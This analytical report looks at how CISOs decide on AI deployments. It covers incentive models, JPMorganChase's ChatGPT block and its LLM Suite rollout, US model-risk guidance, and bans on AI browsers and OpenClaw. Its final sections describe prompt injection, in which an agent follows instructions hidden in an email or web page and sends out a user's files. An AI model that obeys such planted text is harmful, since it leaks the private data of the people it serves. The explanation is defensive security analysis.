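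The CISO gains nothing if the project succeeds, but an incident would cost the CISO $2 million in lost future pay, legal costs and damage to reputation. At a 2% chance of an incident, approving the project costs the CISO an expected $40,000, which refusing it would avoid. Even at a 0.1% chance, the CISO would still expect to lose $2,000 by approving, whereas the firm would come out ahead at any chance below 10%.

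The sponsor's incentives are skewed the opposite way, towards launching. Suppose the sponsor gets a $500,000 bonus at launch and would lose $1 million after an incident. At a 2% chance of an incident, the expected loss is $20,000, which leaves the sponsor $480,000 ahead. If the incident would cost the firm $1 billion instead of $100 million, the firm's expected loss rises to $20 million, and the project becomes worth minus $10 million. The sponsor's expected gain stays the same, and the sponsor would favour the project until the chance of an incident reached 50%.

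The CISO's incentives also distort the conditions attached to an approval. Suppose an incident would cost the firm $100 million, and an extra control costing $3 million would cut the chance of one from 2% to 0.5%. The control isn't worth buying for the firm, because it saves only $1.5 million on average. But it cuts the CISO's expected personal loss from $40,000 to $10,000, and the CISO pays nothing because the money comes from the sponsor's budget. A long list of required controls may therefore be a milder way of refusing the project.

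### Which changes would alter the CISO's answer

Firms can change these terms in several ways, and the table shows one change at a time. The CISO's career loss stays at $2 million whether the incident costs the firm $100 million or $1 billion. The firm should approve the project that could lose $100 million and refuse the one that could lose $1 billion.

| Change | CISO's expected result from approving | CISO's expected result from refusing | Answer if the loss is $100 million | Answer if the loss is $1 billion |
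|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$40,000 | $0 | Refuse | Refuse |
| CISO gets $50,000 of the launch bonus | +$10,000 | $0 | Approve | Approve |
| Sponsor signs a risk acceptance, which cuts the CISO's career loss to $500,000 | −$10,000 | $0 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Indemnity and insurance pay $500,000 of the CISO's loss | −$30,000 | $0 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Every refusal costs the CISO $60,000 | −$40,000 | −$60,000 | Approve | Approve |
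| Refusal costs the CISO 1% of the firm's expected net gain | −$40,000 | −$80,000, or $0 if the project is worth less than nothing | Approve | Refuse |

A shared bonus changes the CISO's decision once it exceeds $40,000, but it gives the CISO the sponsor's bias. Tying the bonus to the project's profit is of limited help if the CISO doesn't share the losses. With 1% of any profit and nothing after a loss, the CISO's expected bonus is $98,000 whether an incident would cost $100 million or $1 billion, so the CISO approves both projects. To make the size of the loss matter, the firm would have to take money back from the CISO after a disaster, and few people could pay 1% of a billion-dollar loss. Such bonuses also conflict with the Basel Committee's advice that banks judge risk staff mainly on their own function's objectives.

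A signed risk acceptance moves some of the blame to the person who wanted the project. In the example, it reduces the CISO's fear but doesn't change the answer, because the CISO still gains nothing by approving. It may matter more in practice than it does in the table, because a CISO who only advises can give an honest estimate. But the signature does little to restrain the sponsor. With a $500,000 bonus and a 2% chance of an incident, the sponsor would turn the project down only if an incident would cost them personally more than $25 million.

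Indemnity is the firm's promise to pay an executive's legal costs, and often settlements and judgments, in job-related cases. Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, lets a firm indemnify officers who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving its interests. Directors' and officers' insurance repays the firm for what it spends on indemnity, and usually pays the executive directly if the firm is bankrupt or legally barred from paying. Some policies cover only formally appointed officers, so a CISO should check whether the role is included. Policies also commonly exclude deliberate fraud and crime once a court has made a final finding. These protections would help a defendant in Brown's position, who faces years of legal bills without any finding of wrongdoing, much more than someone who, like Sullivan, deceived a regulator. Neither indemnity nor insurance can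 restore a lost job or a damaged reputation, which is why the CISO in the example still refuses.

A fixed penalty for every refusal is also too crude, since it pushes the CISO to approve dangerous projects along with good ones. In the table, only a penalty that depends on the project's value leads the CISO to the right decision in both cases. A firm could apply it in the CISO's annual appraisal by asking someone independent to estimate what the refused projects would have been worth. That estimate must include possible losses as well as earnings, and it shouldn't come from the sponsor, who has an incentive to inflate it.

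Modest changes could also work in combination. If a risk acceptance cuts the CISO's expected loss to $10,000, a much smaller reward or appraisal cost is enough to change the decision. This is probably the best argument for indemnity and signed acceptances, which look useless in the table on their own.

### Research on defensive decisions

Psychologists call a choice defensive when a person picks an option that is worse for the organisation because it better protects them if something goes wrong. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2019) surveyed 950 managers in a public administration, who described about a quarter of their most important decisions as defensive. People are unlikely to exaggerate a habit that makes them look bad, so the true share may be higher. But public managers rarely earn bonuses for taking successful risks, so the figure may not apply to companies.

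Researchers have studied the problem most thoroughly in medicine, where doctors may order unnecessary tests for fear of a lawsuit. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 824 specialists in Pennsylvania, and 93% said they practised defensively. They answered during a dispute over the cost of malpractice insurance, which gave them a reason to complain. Still, most doctors are insured against such claims, so the result fits the idea that insurance alone does not remove the fear of blame.

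*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) used hospital records to compare elderly heart patients in US states that had directly limited doctors' liability with patients in states that had not. Spending fell by 5% to 9% in the states that limited liability, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications, so some of the earlier caution had apparently not helped patients. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of CISOs, who face lawsuits far less often than doctors do. A breach can also harm millions of people who had no say in the decision, so extra caution may bring more benefit in security than it did in those hospitals.

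### Responsibility for AI without matching support

The problem gets worse when a CISO answers for AI systems that other people choose and run. Jones (2026), in *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use*, reports on a survey of 1,600 CISOs worldwide for the security company Proofpoint. About 85% said the safe use of AI assistants and automation was a top priority for the next two years. Eight in ten said their firms expected them to manage AI-related security risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise. Proofpoint's resident CISO, Patrick Joyce, told Jones that CISOs "can't own the risk alone".

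The 80% figure is weak evidence of how badly CISOs lack support, because most department heads would probably say they need more resources and Proofpoint sells products to the people it surveyed. The figure also does not show that CISOs refuse projects out of fear. An understaffed team has long queues even when its leader wants to approve projects, and a CISO who fears blame might keep refusing them even with a full team.

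TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that firms may blame CISOs for AI incidents they had no power to prevent, and the experts it consulted want CISOs' authority to match their accountability. If a CISO can object before launch but cannot limit an AI agent's access or switch it off afterwards, refusal is the only protection available, and the CISO will tend to refuse projects that would be acceptable with a few limits. Giving the CISO the power to pause a running system could therefore make approvals easier to get.

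### Duty and knowledge as other explanations

The worked example leaves out professional duty. If CISOs cared only about their own careers and gained nothing from a launch, they would refuse every project with any risk. Large firms do approve AI projects, so CISOs must have other motives, or their colleagues often overrule them. Many CISOs feel responsible for the customers whose data they protect, and some see helping the business as part of the job. Refusing a project is also risky, because employees may use an unapproved tool instead and the CISO could be blamed for the resulting leak.

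A cautious CISO may also know more than the sponsor. In the example, everyone agrees that the chance of an incident is 2%. Suppose the CISO has seen similar systems fail elsewhere and puts it at 15%. The expected loss is then $15 million against earnings of $10 million, and even a CISO with no personal stake would refuse. Sponsors may run only a few such projects in a career, so at a 2% chance most will never see an incident. Security staff hear about failures at many firms, but this can mislead them, because they hear much less about the systems that ran without trouble.

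Firms can partly tell these motives apart. If the CISO can name a test or control that would change their decision, the objection is probably about the system itself. If the CISO approves the same system as soon as someone else signs, fear of blame is a likelier reason. However, a CISO may also properly insist that the sponsor accept a risk the sponsor owns.

A firm can also record each side's estimates and compare them with what happens. If the CISO's estimate of a 15% chance of an incident per project were right, 20 similar projects would have only about a 4% chance of finishing without one. At 2% per project, the chance would be about 67%. Twenty projects without an incident would therefore be strong evidence against the CISO's estimate, provided the projects were independent and the firm would have noticed an incident. The firm could not use the same record to tell a 2% risk from a 3%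 risk, a difference of $10 million in expected loss per project if an incident would cost $1 billion.

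## How JPMorganChase blocked ChatGPT and then built its own system

JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, blocked ChatGPT at work within about three months of its release in November 2022. Two years after the release, the bank had given about 200,000 employees access to language models through its own system. Its chief risk officer, Ashley Bacon, supported both steps, so he doesn't fit the description of a reviewer who refuses launches because they bring him no reward.

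The fullest account is *JPMorganChase* (Bojinov, Lakhani and Lane, 2025), a Harvard Business School teaching case. The school paid for it, but the bank reviewed and approved it before publication, and almost everyone it quotes works for the bank. It is probably reliable on dates and procedures, but it is a weaker guide to failures and quarrels, which the bank had little reason to publicise.

### Why the chief risk officer blocked it

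Bacon found ChatGPT "instantly amazing" and wrote to the bank's operating committee, its top executives, the day he tried it. He urged them to open accounts and experiment on their personal devices. But he worried that employees using it on the bank's network might enter confidential information, so the bank blocked ChatGPT at work while it developed an internal version for every employee.

The two instructions are consistent because the danger was in sharing confidential data with ChatGPT. An executive can learn what ChatGPT does by planning a holiday on a private phone without revealing anything about a client, but an analyst who pastes in a draft merger agreement has given it to an outside company. A network block can't stop anyone from retyping a document on a phone, so Bacon was relying on the executives' discretion, which is easier with a committee of about 15 people than with a workforce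 of roughly 300,000.

Press reports at the time made the block sound more routine. *A major bank has banned ChatGPT* (Estrada, 2023) cited the Telegraph's report that the restriction was one of the bank's standard controls on outside software, not a response to any particular event. Both accounts can be true, since software controls are the obvious way to carry out a CRO's decision, and neither mentions a leak. But Bacon was speaking two years later, after the bank had succeeded, and hindsight may have made the block look more like the first step of a plan. The bank signed a contract for a safer version the month after the block, which supports his account, because large banks rarely negotiate such contracts in a few weeks.

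### From the contract to the intake portal

The March 2023 contract was with Microsoft, which sold access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. It gave the bank the protection it needed to run client data through the models. Derek Waldron, the chief analytics officer, said the bank had never before used confidential data at scale on computers it shared with other customers. Teresa Heitsenrether, the chief data and analytics officer, had two further requirements. No outside company could train its models on the bank's data, and the system had to comply with changing rules in many countries. (She will retire at the end of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Chief Teresa Heitsenrether Plans Year-End Retirement* (2026).)

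The bank then built a platform that sits between its employees and the models. An employee signs in through the bank's existing access controls and types into a window that looks like ChatGPT. The platform passes the prompt to a model and logs both the prompt and the answer. It can also draw on internal documents, and it lets the bank replace one company's model with another's. Waldron said that in 2023 nobody knew which vendor would win. The bank tests each new model for safety and security before adding it, according to American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI*.

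Meanwhile, business teams were looking for uses, and within weeks a central intake portal held 1,000 of their ideas. No bank could fully review that many. If each review took one team four weeks, ten teams would need nearly eight years.

### A full review for some uses and a lighter one for others

Bacon said that nobody at the bank may use an AI model without registering it, and that developers must test each use case. An independent risk team carried out model validation for high-risk uses, including anything that customers would see. For low-risk uses, typically internal tools, the sponsor and the bank's control staff together carried out a shorter risk and control assessment. For these uses, a person usually checked the output before anyone acted on it.

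Sponsors can be too optimistic when they help assess their own projects, so the bank had its compliance and operational risk department review every assessment. The scheme also depends on sorting the requests correctly. An internal tool that can move money may be more dangerous than a customer chatbot that only gives branch opening hours. Bojinov and colleagues describe low-risk uses as "typically" internal, which suggests that the bank allows for such exceptions, but they don't say how it identifies them.

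The private bank, which serves wealthy clients, added its own safeguards. Its advisers remained responsible for what they told clients and could open the documents behind each answer. Specialists checked a sample of answers, and logs made bad ones traceable. The technology team in asset and wealth management, the division that includes the private bank, also built 12 layers of controls to reduce false answers.

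In an early pilot of PlanningGPT, which answered advisers' questions about estate planning from 350 internal documents, 600 advisers asked 4,300 questions and specialists graded 3,700 of the answers. They judged half correct and fully robust, and another 40% correct but only partly robust. About 10% met neither standard. The specialists had deliberately included answers that looked riskier than average, so the tool's everyday performance may have been better. In an improved version that also used public information, 90% of answers were fully robust and 6% partly robust. The remaining 4% were inadequate, which helps explain why the bank kept an adviser between the tool and the client.

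### From a handful of users to 200,000

The bank called its general assistant LLM Suite (short for large language model). A handful of people had access in January 2024, 100 in April and 1,000 in May, when the bank approved it for general release. Bojinov and colleagues attribute these low numbers to early testing and governance requirements. The number of users then doubled in five days and reached 200,000, about two-thirds of the workforce, by November. JPMorganChase's *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025) reports a slightly slower pace, with eight months from a summer release to 200,000 users.

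Those are people with access, and far fewer used the system regularly. About 30% were active at first, rising to 50% once the rollout was large. AI News (2025) reports that 200,000 employees use LLM Suite daily, but it also quotes Waldron as saying that a little under half of employees use generative AI tools every day, which is fewer than 150,000 people in a workforce of around 300,000. In 2026, the bank still cited 200,000 employees with access, according to *How JPMorgan’s CIO is reshaping work at the bank*.

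The bank has been slower with AI agents. In a June 2026 interview, Waldron said it planned to deploy agents later that year that could work unsupervised for an hour or two, but that security concerns meant they weren't quite ready for use across a large company (*摩根大通计划年内部署更强大的AI智能体 可自主运行更长时间*, 2026, from the Chinese financial news site 中财网). In October the bank also said it was keeping other companies' agents out of customer accounts (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026).

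Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, said in October 2025 that the bank spent about $2 billion a year on AI and gained roughly as much (Zerey, 2026, *What Did JPMorgan's 450 AI Use Cases Change in Banking?*). In 2024 the bank had valued its existing AI work, in areas such as fraud prevention, trading and credit, at up to $1.5 billion. AI News reports that the benefits grow by 30% to 40% a year, which would turn $1.5 billion into about $2 billion, consistent with Dimon's figure. Much of the gain probably comes from older kinds of AI, so it is hard to tell from these figures how much LLM Suite contributes.

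Waldron also credits AI tools with raising the private bank's gross sales by about 20%. Some of that increase could have come from rising markets or new hires, since there was no comparison group of advisers who lacked the tools. Ducellier (2026) reports in *JPMorgan Chase* that JPMorganChase had deployed about 1,000 AI use cases by September 2026, and that only 5% had a "significant" impact. If so, delaying a typical project costs the bank little, but delaying one of the best 50 could cost it a great deal, and a reviewer can't reliably tell beforehand which projects those are.

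### Where the bank's executives disagreed

Mary Erdoes, who runs asset and wealth management, pushed hardest for speed. When some colleagues suggested giving access only to managing directors, she insisted that everyone in her division should have it, including administrative assistants. When colleagues objected that the technology didn't test perfectly, she answered, "Have you met the regular humans doing the work today?" She argued that models were improving so quickly that "there's danger in being a follower", and that prompts and feedback from 200,000 people could help the bank stay ahead.

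The bank's history gives her warning about followers only limited support. The bank blocked ChatGPT and took more than a year to release a substitute, yet it has led the research firm Evident's ranking of banks' AI capabilities since the ranking began in 2023. The delay may have done little damage because rivals faced the same problems with confidential data and false answers. It could have done much more damage if one of them had solved those problems a year earlier.

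Her comparison with human workers is a better argument. Reviewers who demand perfection from AI will reject systems that make fewer mistakes than the people now doing the job. However, human mistakes tend to be scattered. An adviser who misremembers a tax rule misleads their own clients, whereas a system that relies on an outdated document can give thousands of advisers the same wrong answer. The private bank's testers found that outdated documents often caused incorrect answers.

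On the risk side, Bacon's first concern was confidential data. Waldron was enthusiastic about the technology but said the bank would not launch a system until it had managed the risk of false output in proportion to the level of human oversight. Risk staff also worried about bias and doubted that a human check would remove every error. Bacon observed that employees soon learn to trust their tools and may stop checking the answers against other sources.

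This last worry matters because the lighter review depends on people checking. Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 client memos and gets 10% of them wrong. If alert advisers catch 90% of the bad memos, 10 get through. If a better version gets 5% wrong but the advisers relax and catch half of the bad memos, 25 get through. AI News notes that reviewers may stop looking carefully when a system is right 85% to 95% of the time. The remedy is to measure both how many errors the model makes and how many of them reviewers catch, for example by planting known mistakes.

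Employees as well as control functions caused delay. Some thought generative AI was a repeat of the dot-com or blockchain hype, others feared for their jobs, and engineers were busy with existing projects. Erdoes's division held "AI Days" to overcome this reluctance, and senior managers knew that taking part in the first one would count in their performance reviews.

By March 2025 the debate had moved on to clients, and Erdoes asked whether to offer them a version of Coach, the assistant that some 3,000 private bank advisers were using. Heitsenrether saw the appeal but said the technology wasn't ready for clients. The private bank had already seen the drawbacks of waiting, because it hadn't offered clients full online trading until March 2024. Karen Donnelly, its head of digital, called that a problem and said clients had since made 120,000 trades themselves. But an online trading system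 carries out the orders clients enter, whereas Coach could give them wrong information with no adviser there to correct it.

Erdoes, Heitsenrether and Bacon all sat on the operating committee with Dimon and the general counsel, so the sponsor and the CRO could argue as equals. The bank's CISO was not among the committee's 15 members in March 2025. The published account doesn't mention Dimon overruling anyone, but an account approved by the bank might well leave that out.

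### What US guidance on model risk asks of banks

The bank's independent validation follows a practice that banks developed for older statistical models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that the Federal Reserve labelled SR 11-7. It dealt with model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017.

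SR 11-7 had three main parts. The first was sound development, implementation and use, which meant that a bank should state what a model is for, choose suitable data and methods, test the model, and avoid unsuitable uses. The second was validation, normally by people who neither built the model nor depended on it. The third was governance, which included board oversight, written policies, clear responsibilities and an inventory of all the bank's models. The principle of "effective challenge" applied to all three parts, meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

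When validators review a model that predicts which borrowers will fail to repay, they first ask whether its design makes sense, for example whether its data include a recession. They then compare its predictions with actual defaults. If it predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 450 do, they look for the cause and may require the developers to rebuild it. After launch, the bank watches for changes in the economy or in its customers that would make the model less accurate.

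This method suits language models poorly. SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and a draft email isn't an estimate. Validators can test a loan model for its one intended job, but LLM Suite's users apply it to thousands of jobs. The standard tests also work less well on language models, as the table shows.

| Part of validation | Loan default model | Language model that answers employees' questions |
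|---|---|---|
| Is the design sound? | Validators examine the formula, data and assumptions | The vendor keeps much of the design and training data secret, and nobody can fully trace how the model reaches an answer |
| Do the results match reality? | Validators compare predicted defaults with actual ones | Later events settle few of the answers, so specialists must grade them |
| Does it still work? | The bank watches for changes in borrowers and the economy | The bank must also watch for vendor updates and for new uses that employees invent |

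Validation can still be useful for a language model, as the PlanningGPT test showed, but grading thousands of answers takes a lot of specialist time, and the result applies to only one use. If examiners expect the full procedure for every use of a general assistant, a cautious CRO has a good reason to delay all of them.

### How regulators changed the guidance in 2026

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas of sound development, validation and governance but adds that banks should match their effort to each model's importance. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, the rigour of validation matters more than where the validators sit in the organisation. Failing to follow the guidance will not by itself bring supervisory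 criticism, though examiners may still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but leaves older kinds of AI within scope. A bank must therefore decide for itself which controls suit a language model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that these tools are still subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), an OCC bulletin issued the same day, says the agencies will ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

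The exclusion removed a poorly suited standard without at first replacing it. An opinion article in American Banker argues that rigid use of SR 11-7 had slowed careful deployment, but that examiners would still ask banks how they test and challenge generative AI. It adds that the GAO, Congress's audit office, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though it was labeled guidance. The article's concern is reasonable, since a CRO who can't tell what an examiner will expect may keep using the old procedure because it is the easiest to defend.

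Examiners kept asking about AI, and by June they were raising it in routine bank examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

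JPMorganChase's main bank has a national charter, so the OCC's approach matters more to it. On 4 November the agency announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), mainly covering generative AI and agents. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI in general.) In the framework (OCC, 2026), the agency tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. It suggests that controls should be stricter when failure would have worse consequences, when the bank gives the system more power and when humans oversee it less, however sophisticated the technology is. By that standard, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

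The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), says that some model-risk principles may still be useful for generative AI. Banks may adapt how often and how independently they test a system according to its consequences, how fast it changes and how much its answers vary. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, but a bank's risk staff can cite it when they approve a low-risk tool after a short review. JPMorganChase's two levels of review from 2023 already fit the framework's general approach.

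### What finance staff expect auditors to accept

Banks need evidence about their AI systems for auditors and internal compliance reviewers as well as outside regulators. For *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026) interviewed six security specialists at banks and consultancies about using AI to analyse information on cyberattacks. One security officer said that auditors would not accept a system's conclusion if staff could not explain how the system had reached it. A team leader said that staff had to justify AI output in internal compliance reviews before using it to respond to an incident. One participant said that nobody really told staff when a new tool had last been retrained or how anyone measured its performance.

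The study explains how an expected audit can stop a project before an auditor sees it, but it can't show how common this is. All the interviewees were security or AI specialists, so the study records what they expected auditors to do. Only eight of the 14 respondents to the accompanying survey worked in finance. Of the 12 who apparently answered a question about regulators' demands for explanations, 11 were at least somewhat concerned. The paper's abstract reports that 57.1% of respondents used AI infrequently, but its results give the same percentage for daily use.

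Auditors who reject everything they can't fully explain may be asking for more than they need. Coach links its answers to the bank's own documents, with page references. An adviser or auditor can use the links to check whether a sentence is true, even without knowing how the model produced it. This works well for a question about estate planning rules, but is less helpful when a system flags an unusual pattern of network traffic, because no document contains the right answer.

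Karaosman and colleagues also found that finance employees used public language models despite their firms' restrictions. If JPMorganChase had blocked ChatGPT and offered nothing else, some of its staff would probably have done the same.

### What the block cost and what it bought

JPMorganChase probably lost little by blocking ChatGPT, and the block was easy to reverse. In early 2023 the realistic alternative was to let employees use the public chatbot without confidential data, which would have ruled out much of a banker's work. Once the bank had its Microsoft contract, its technical teams could experiment with the same models while ChatGPT remained blocked. The block kept many thousands of employees from pasting client information into a service for which the bank had no suitable contract, though nobody can say whether it prevented a serious leak.

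The slow release of LLM Suite cost more. Heitsenrether said in 2025 that users gained one or two hours a week on average. Suppose the 30% of 200,000 users who were active from the start would each have saved one hour a week during the roughly 17 weeks between the first tests in January 2024 and approval in May. That comes to about a million hours, or $100 million at an assumed cost of $100 an hour. The true loss was probably lower, because the early tool was less useful and saved time doesn't always become profit. Waldron has said that hours saved here and there often just move the bottleneck to another part of the process.

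Karaosman and colleagues put the cost of the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit reporting company, at more than $1.4 billion. If avoiding a loss of that size were the only benefit, four months of testing would have had to cut its probability by about seven percentage points to justify a $100 million delay. That seems a lot for an internal drafting tool that already ran under a protective contract. But testing also fixed faults and may have reduced false answers, which do harm of their own. The public figures therefore support the block more clearly than they support limiting the system to 1,000 users until May 2024.

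### Whether a firm with less money could copy it

The bank's technology budget was about $14 billion a year when it blocked ChatGPT, $17 billion in late 2024 and $19.8 billion in 2026. It would have spent most of that money even without LLM Suite, whose own cost is not public. Still, the bank had advantages that few firms share. It employed 63,000 technology staff in early 2025, its asset and wealth management business alone had 150 data scientists and machine learning experts working on generative AI, and much of its data was already in modern systems. Evident's chief executive, Alexandra Mousavizadeh, told American Banker that banks starting in 2025 had "a mountain of work to do".

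Other parts of the approach cost little. Any firm can block a consumer product while it looks for a safer one, register its AI uses, review the risky ones more fully and keep logs. It also no longer needs to negotiate an unusual contract or build a platform. Since August 2023, OpenAI has sold a business version of ChatGPT and by default does not train on those customers' data. Other vendors offer similar terms.

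JPMorganChase pays only for the computing its employees use, whereas vendors usually charge for each user. Waldron said per-user fees slow adoption because managers ask what return each person will bring. Suppose a firm pays $30 a month for each of its 5,000 employees, or $1.8 million a year. If only 30% use the tool regularly, the firm spends $1,200 a year per regular user. At $60 an hour, it breaks even if each of them saves 20 hours a year, or less than half an hour a week. By the bank's own estimate of an hour or two saved a week, buying would easily pay off. Paying by use can also become expensive when a tool is popular. By July 2026 the bank was telling its workers to think twice about their AI usage, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026).

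A smaller firm would find it harder to staff the checking. Interviewees told Karaosman and colleagues that hardly anyone understands both security and machine learning, and that some institutions pay for AI features bundled with other software and then leave them switched off. The 2026 model-risk guidance lets outside parties validate a vendor's product, and a firm could apply that idea to generative AI. But an outside tester won't know which estate planning answer would mislead a client. The firm's own specialists have to judge that, and their managers have to free them from other work to do it.

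## Why firms blocked AI browsers and OpenClaw

JPMorganChase blocked ChatGPT mainly because of what employees might type into it. AI browsers and OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate a user's computer, gave security chiefs a second worry, because these products can also act on what they read. In December 2025 the analyst firm Gartner advised CISOs to block every AI browser, and early in 2026 several technology firms barred OpenClaw from work devices. Both the advice and the bans had a sound basis in how the products worked, but there was less evidence of actual damage, and few of those behind them said what would change their minds.

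### Gartner's advice on AI browsers

Gartner sells research and advice to executives, so a CISO who follows its recommendation can cite it if colleagues question the decision. According to Thurrott's *Gartner*, the company defines an AI browser as one with a sidebar where the user can ask an AI system to summarise or discuss an open page, and an agent that can move around websites and complete tasks there, such as filling in a form or booking a flight. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas were the best-known examples.

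In *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, three Gartner analysts wrote that CISOs must block the products "in the foreseeable future", which sounds much longer than the title's "for now". Neither phrase gives CISOs a date or a test for lifting the block. The analysts added that firms with little tolerance for risk might need to keep the block for even longer.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the dangers Gartner had in mind, which vary a lot in seriousness. An employee might have the browser complete compulsory security training, which is a matter for that employee's manager, or the agent might book the wrong flight, which costs the firm a fare. Those two dangers probably couldn't justify a block. But the browser might also send confidential pages to the AI company's computers, give a password to a fake website, or follow instructions an outsider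 has planted in a page, and these dangers could justify one.

Gartner also gave firms the option of assessing the AI service behind the browser and refusing the product only if that service was not trustworthy enough, according to Techzine's *Gartner warns that AI browsers put security under pressure*. Two executives quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* thought this impractical because vendors won't let customers inspect their models and may change their terms later. They have a point about the models, but a firm can still negotiate how long the vendor keeps its data and whether the vendor may train on it. JPMorganChase had settled such questions by contract in 2023. A contract can't stop a browser from following a planted instruction, so this assessment deals with only part of the risk.

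### The OpenClaw bans

OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot and then MoltBot, became hugely popular in January 2026. Users send it requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and it can run commands, manage files and connect to other online services, according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026). Gartner issued a separate warning about it, calling the risks "unacceptable" and the design "insecure by default". By then several cloud companies were already selling access to it, as The Register's *Clouds rush to deliver OpenClaw-as-a-service offerings* reported.

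Wired has the best account of the early bans, and Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* reproduces much of it. On 26 January Jason Grad, the chief executive of Massive, which sells internet proxy tools, told his 20 employees to keep OpenClaw off company hardware and away from work accounts, before any of them had installed it. He called his policy "mitigate first, investigate second". Three days later an employee of the software company Valere suggested OpenClaw in a chat channel for new technology, and the company's president quickly replied that it was strictly banned.

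A Meta executive, speaking anonymously, said he had warned his team that they could be fired for putting OpenClaw on their usual work laptops. He considered the software unpredictable and feared a privacy breach. Headlines such as Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta bans OpenClaw over security fears* overstate his account, since he described an order only to his own team. *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*, a blog post by the security vendor Adversa AI, says that the South Korean firms Naver, Kakao and Karrot banned OpenClaw from their corporate networks and that China barred it from banks, state-owned companies and government agencies.

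Massive could ban the product with one late-night message because its chief executive was in effect the sponsor, the CISO and the final decision-maker. The ban shows how alarming the product looked to people who understood it, but not how a large firm decides when a business leader badly wants such a tool and the CISO objects.

### How a web page can cause an unauthorised action

These products are dangerous because they combine three conditions: the agent reads content that outsiders wrote, can see private data, and can communicate with the outside world. Security specialists increasingly call this combination the "lethal trifecta", according to Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*.

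Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. One message from a stranger contains a request for the agent to send out copies of files from the employee's computer. If the model treats this request as an instruction, it opens the files with the employee's access rights. The file system allows this because it looks like a normal request from an authorised user. The stranger obtains the files without stealing a password or breaking into anything.

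Prompt injection of this kind resembles an older problem that security engineers call the confused deputy, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program with many rights to act for them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to email, contracts and payment systems. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's minor tools can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent did carry out each step, so the firm may take longer to notice.

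Removing any one of the three conditions makes theft much harder. An agent that reads only documents the firm wrote will rarely encounter instructions from a stranger. An agent with no access to private data has little to leak, and one that can't send anything out can't deliver files to a thief, although it might still delete them. An AI browser in ordinary office use meets all three conditions because it reads the open web, works inside the employee's logged-in accounts, and can submit forms. Conventional browsers keep each website's data separate. Alex Lisle of Reality Defender, which makes deepfake detection tools, told TechNewsWorld that an AI browser instead draws on all the open tabs together.

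### Why a warning or a web filter does not remove the risk

Gartner recommended that firms which allow AI browsers teach employees that anything on screen might go to the AI service, so they should close sensitive pages before using the sidebar. This helps prevent leaks that employees can foresee, but people forget. If 5,000 employees each use the sidebar ten times a day and leave a confidential page open once in every thousand uses, the firm has 50 exposures a day. A warning is even less useful against prompt injection, because the employee may never see the text that misleads the agent.

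An ordinary web filter checks a page's address against a list of sites the firm considers dangerous or off limits, so it misses text planted in a product review, shared document or email on a service the firm permits. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in November 2025 the security company Cato Networks showed how attackers could misuse links to legitimate websites to mislead AI browsers. Lionel Litty, the CISO of the browser security company Menlo Security, told TechNewsWorld that "URL filtering alone isn't enough". His reasoning is sound, although his company sells the extra protection.

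Some newer filters look for suspicious instructions in the text itself. The Australian agency and its partners recommend them but say they only partly mitigate the risk. A sentence asking someone to forward an invoice may be an attack or a routine request. Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may do better. A firm therefore has to assume that something will eventually fool the agent, and limit what the agent can do afterwards.

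### Actual harm, known flaws and predictions

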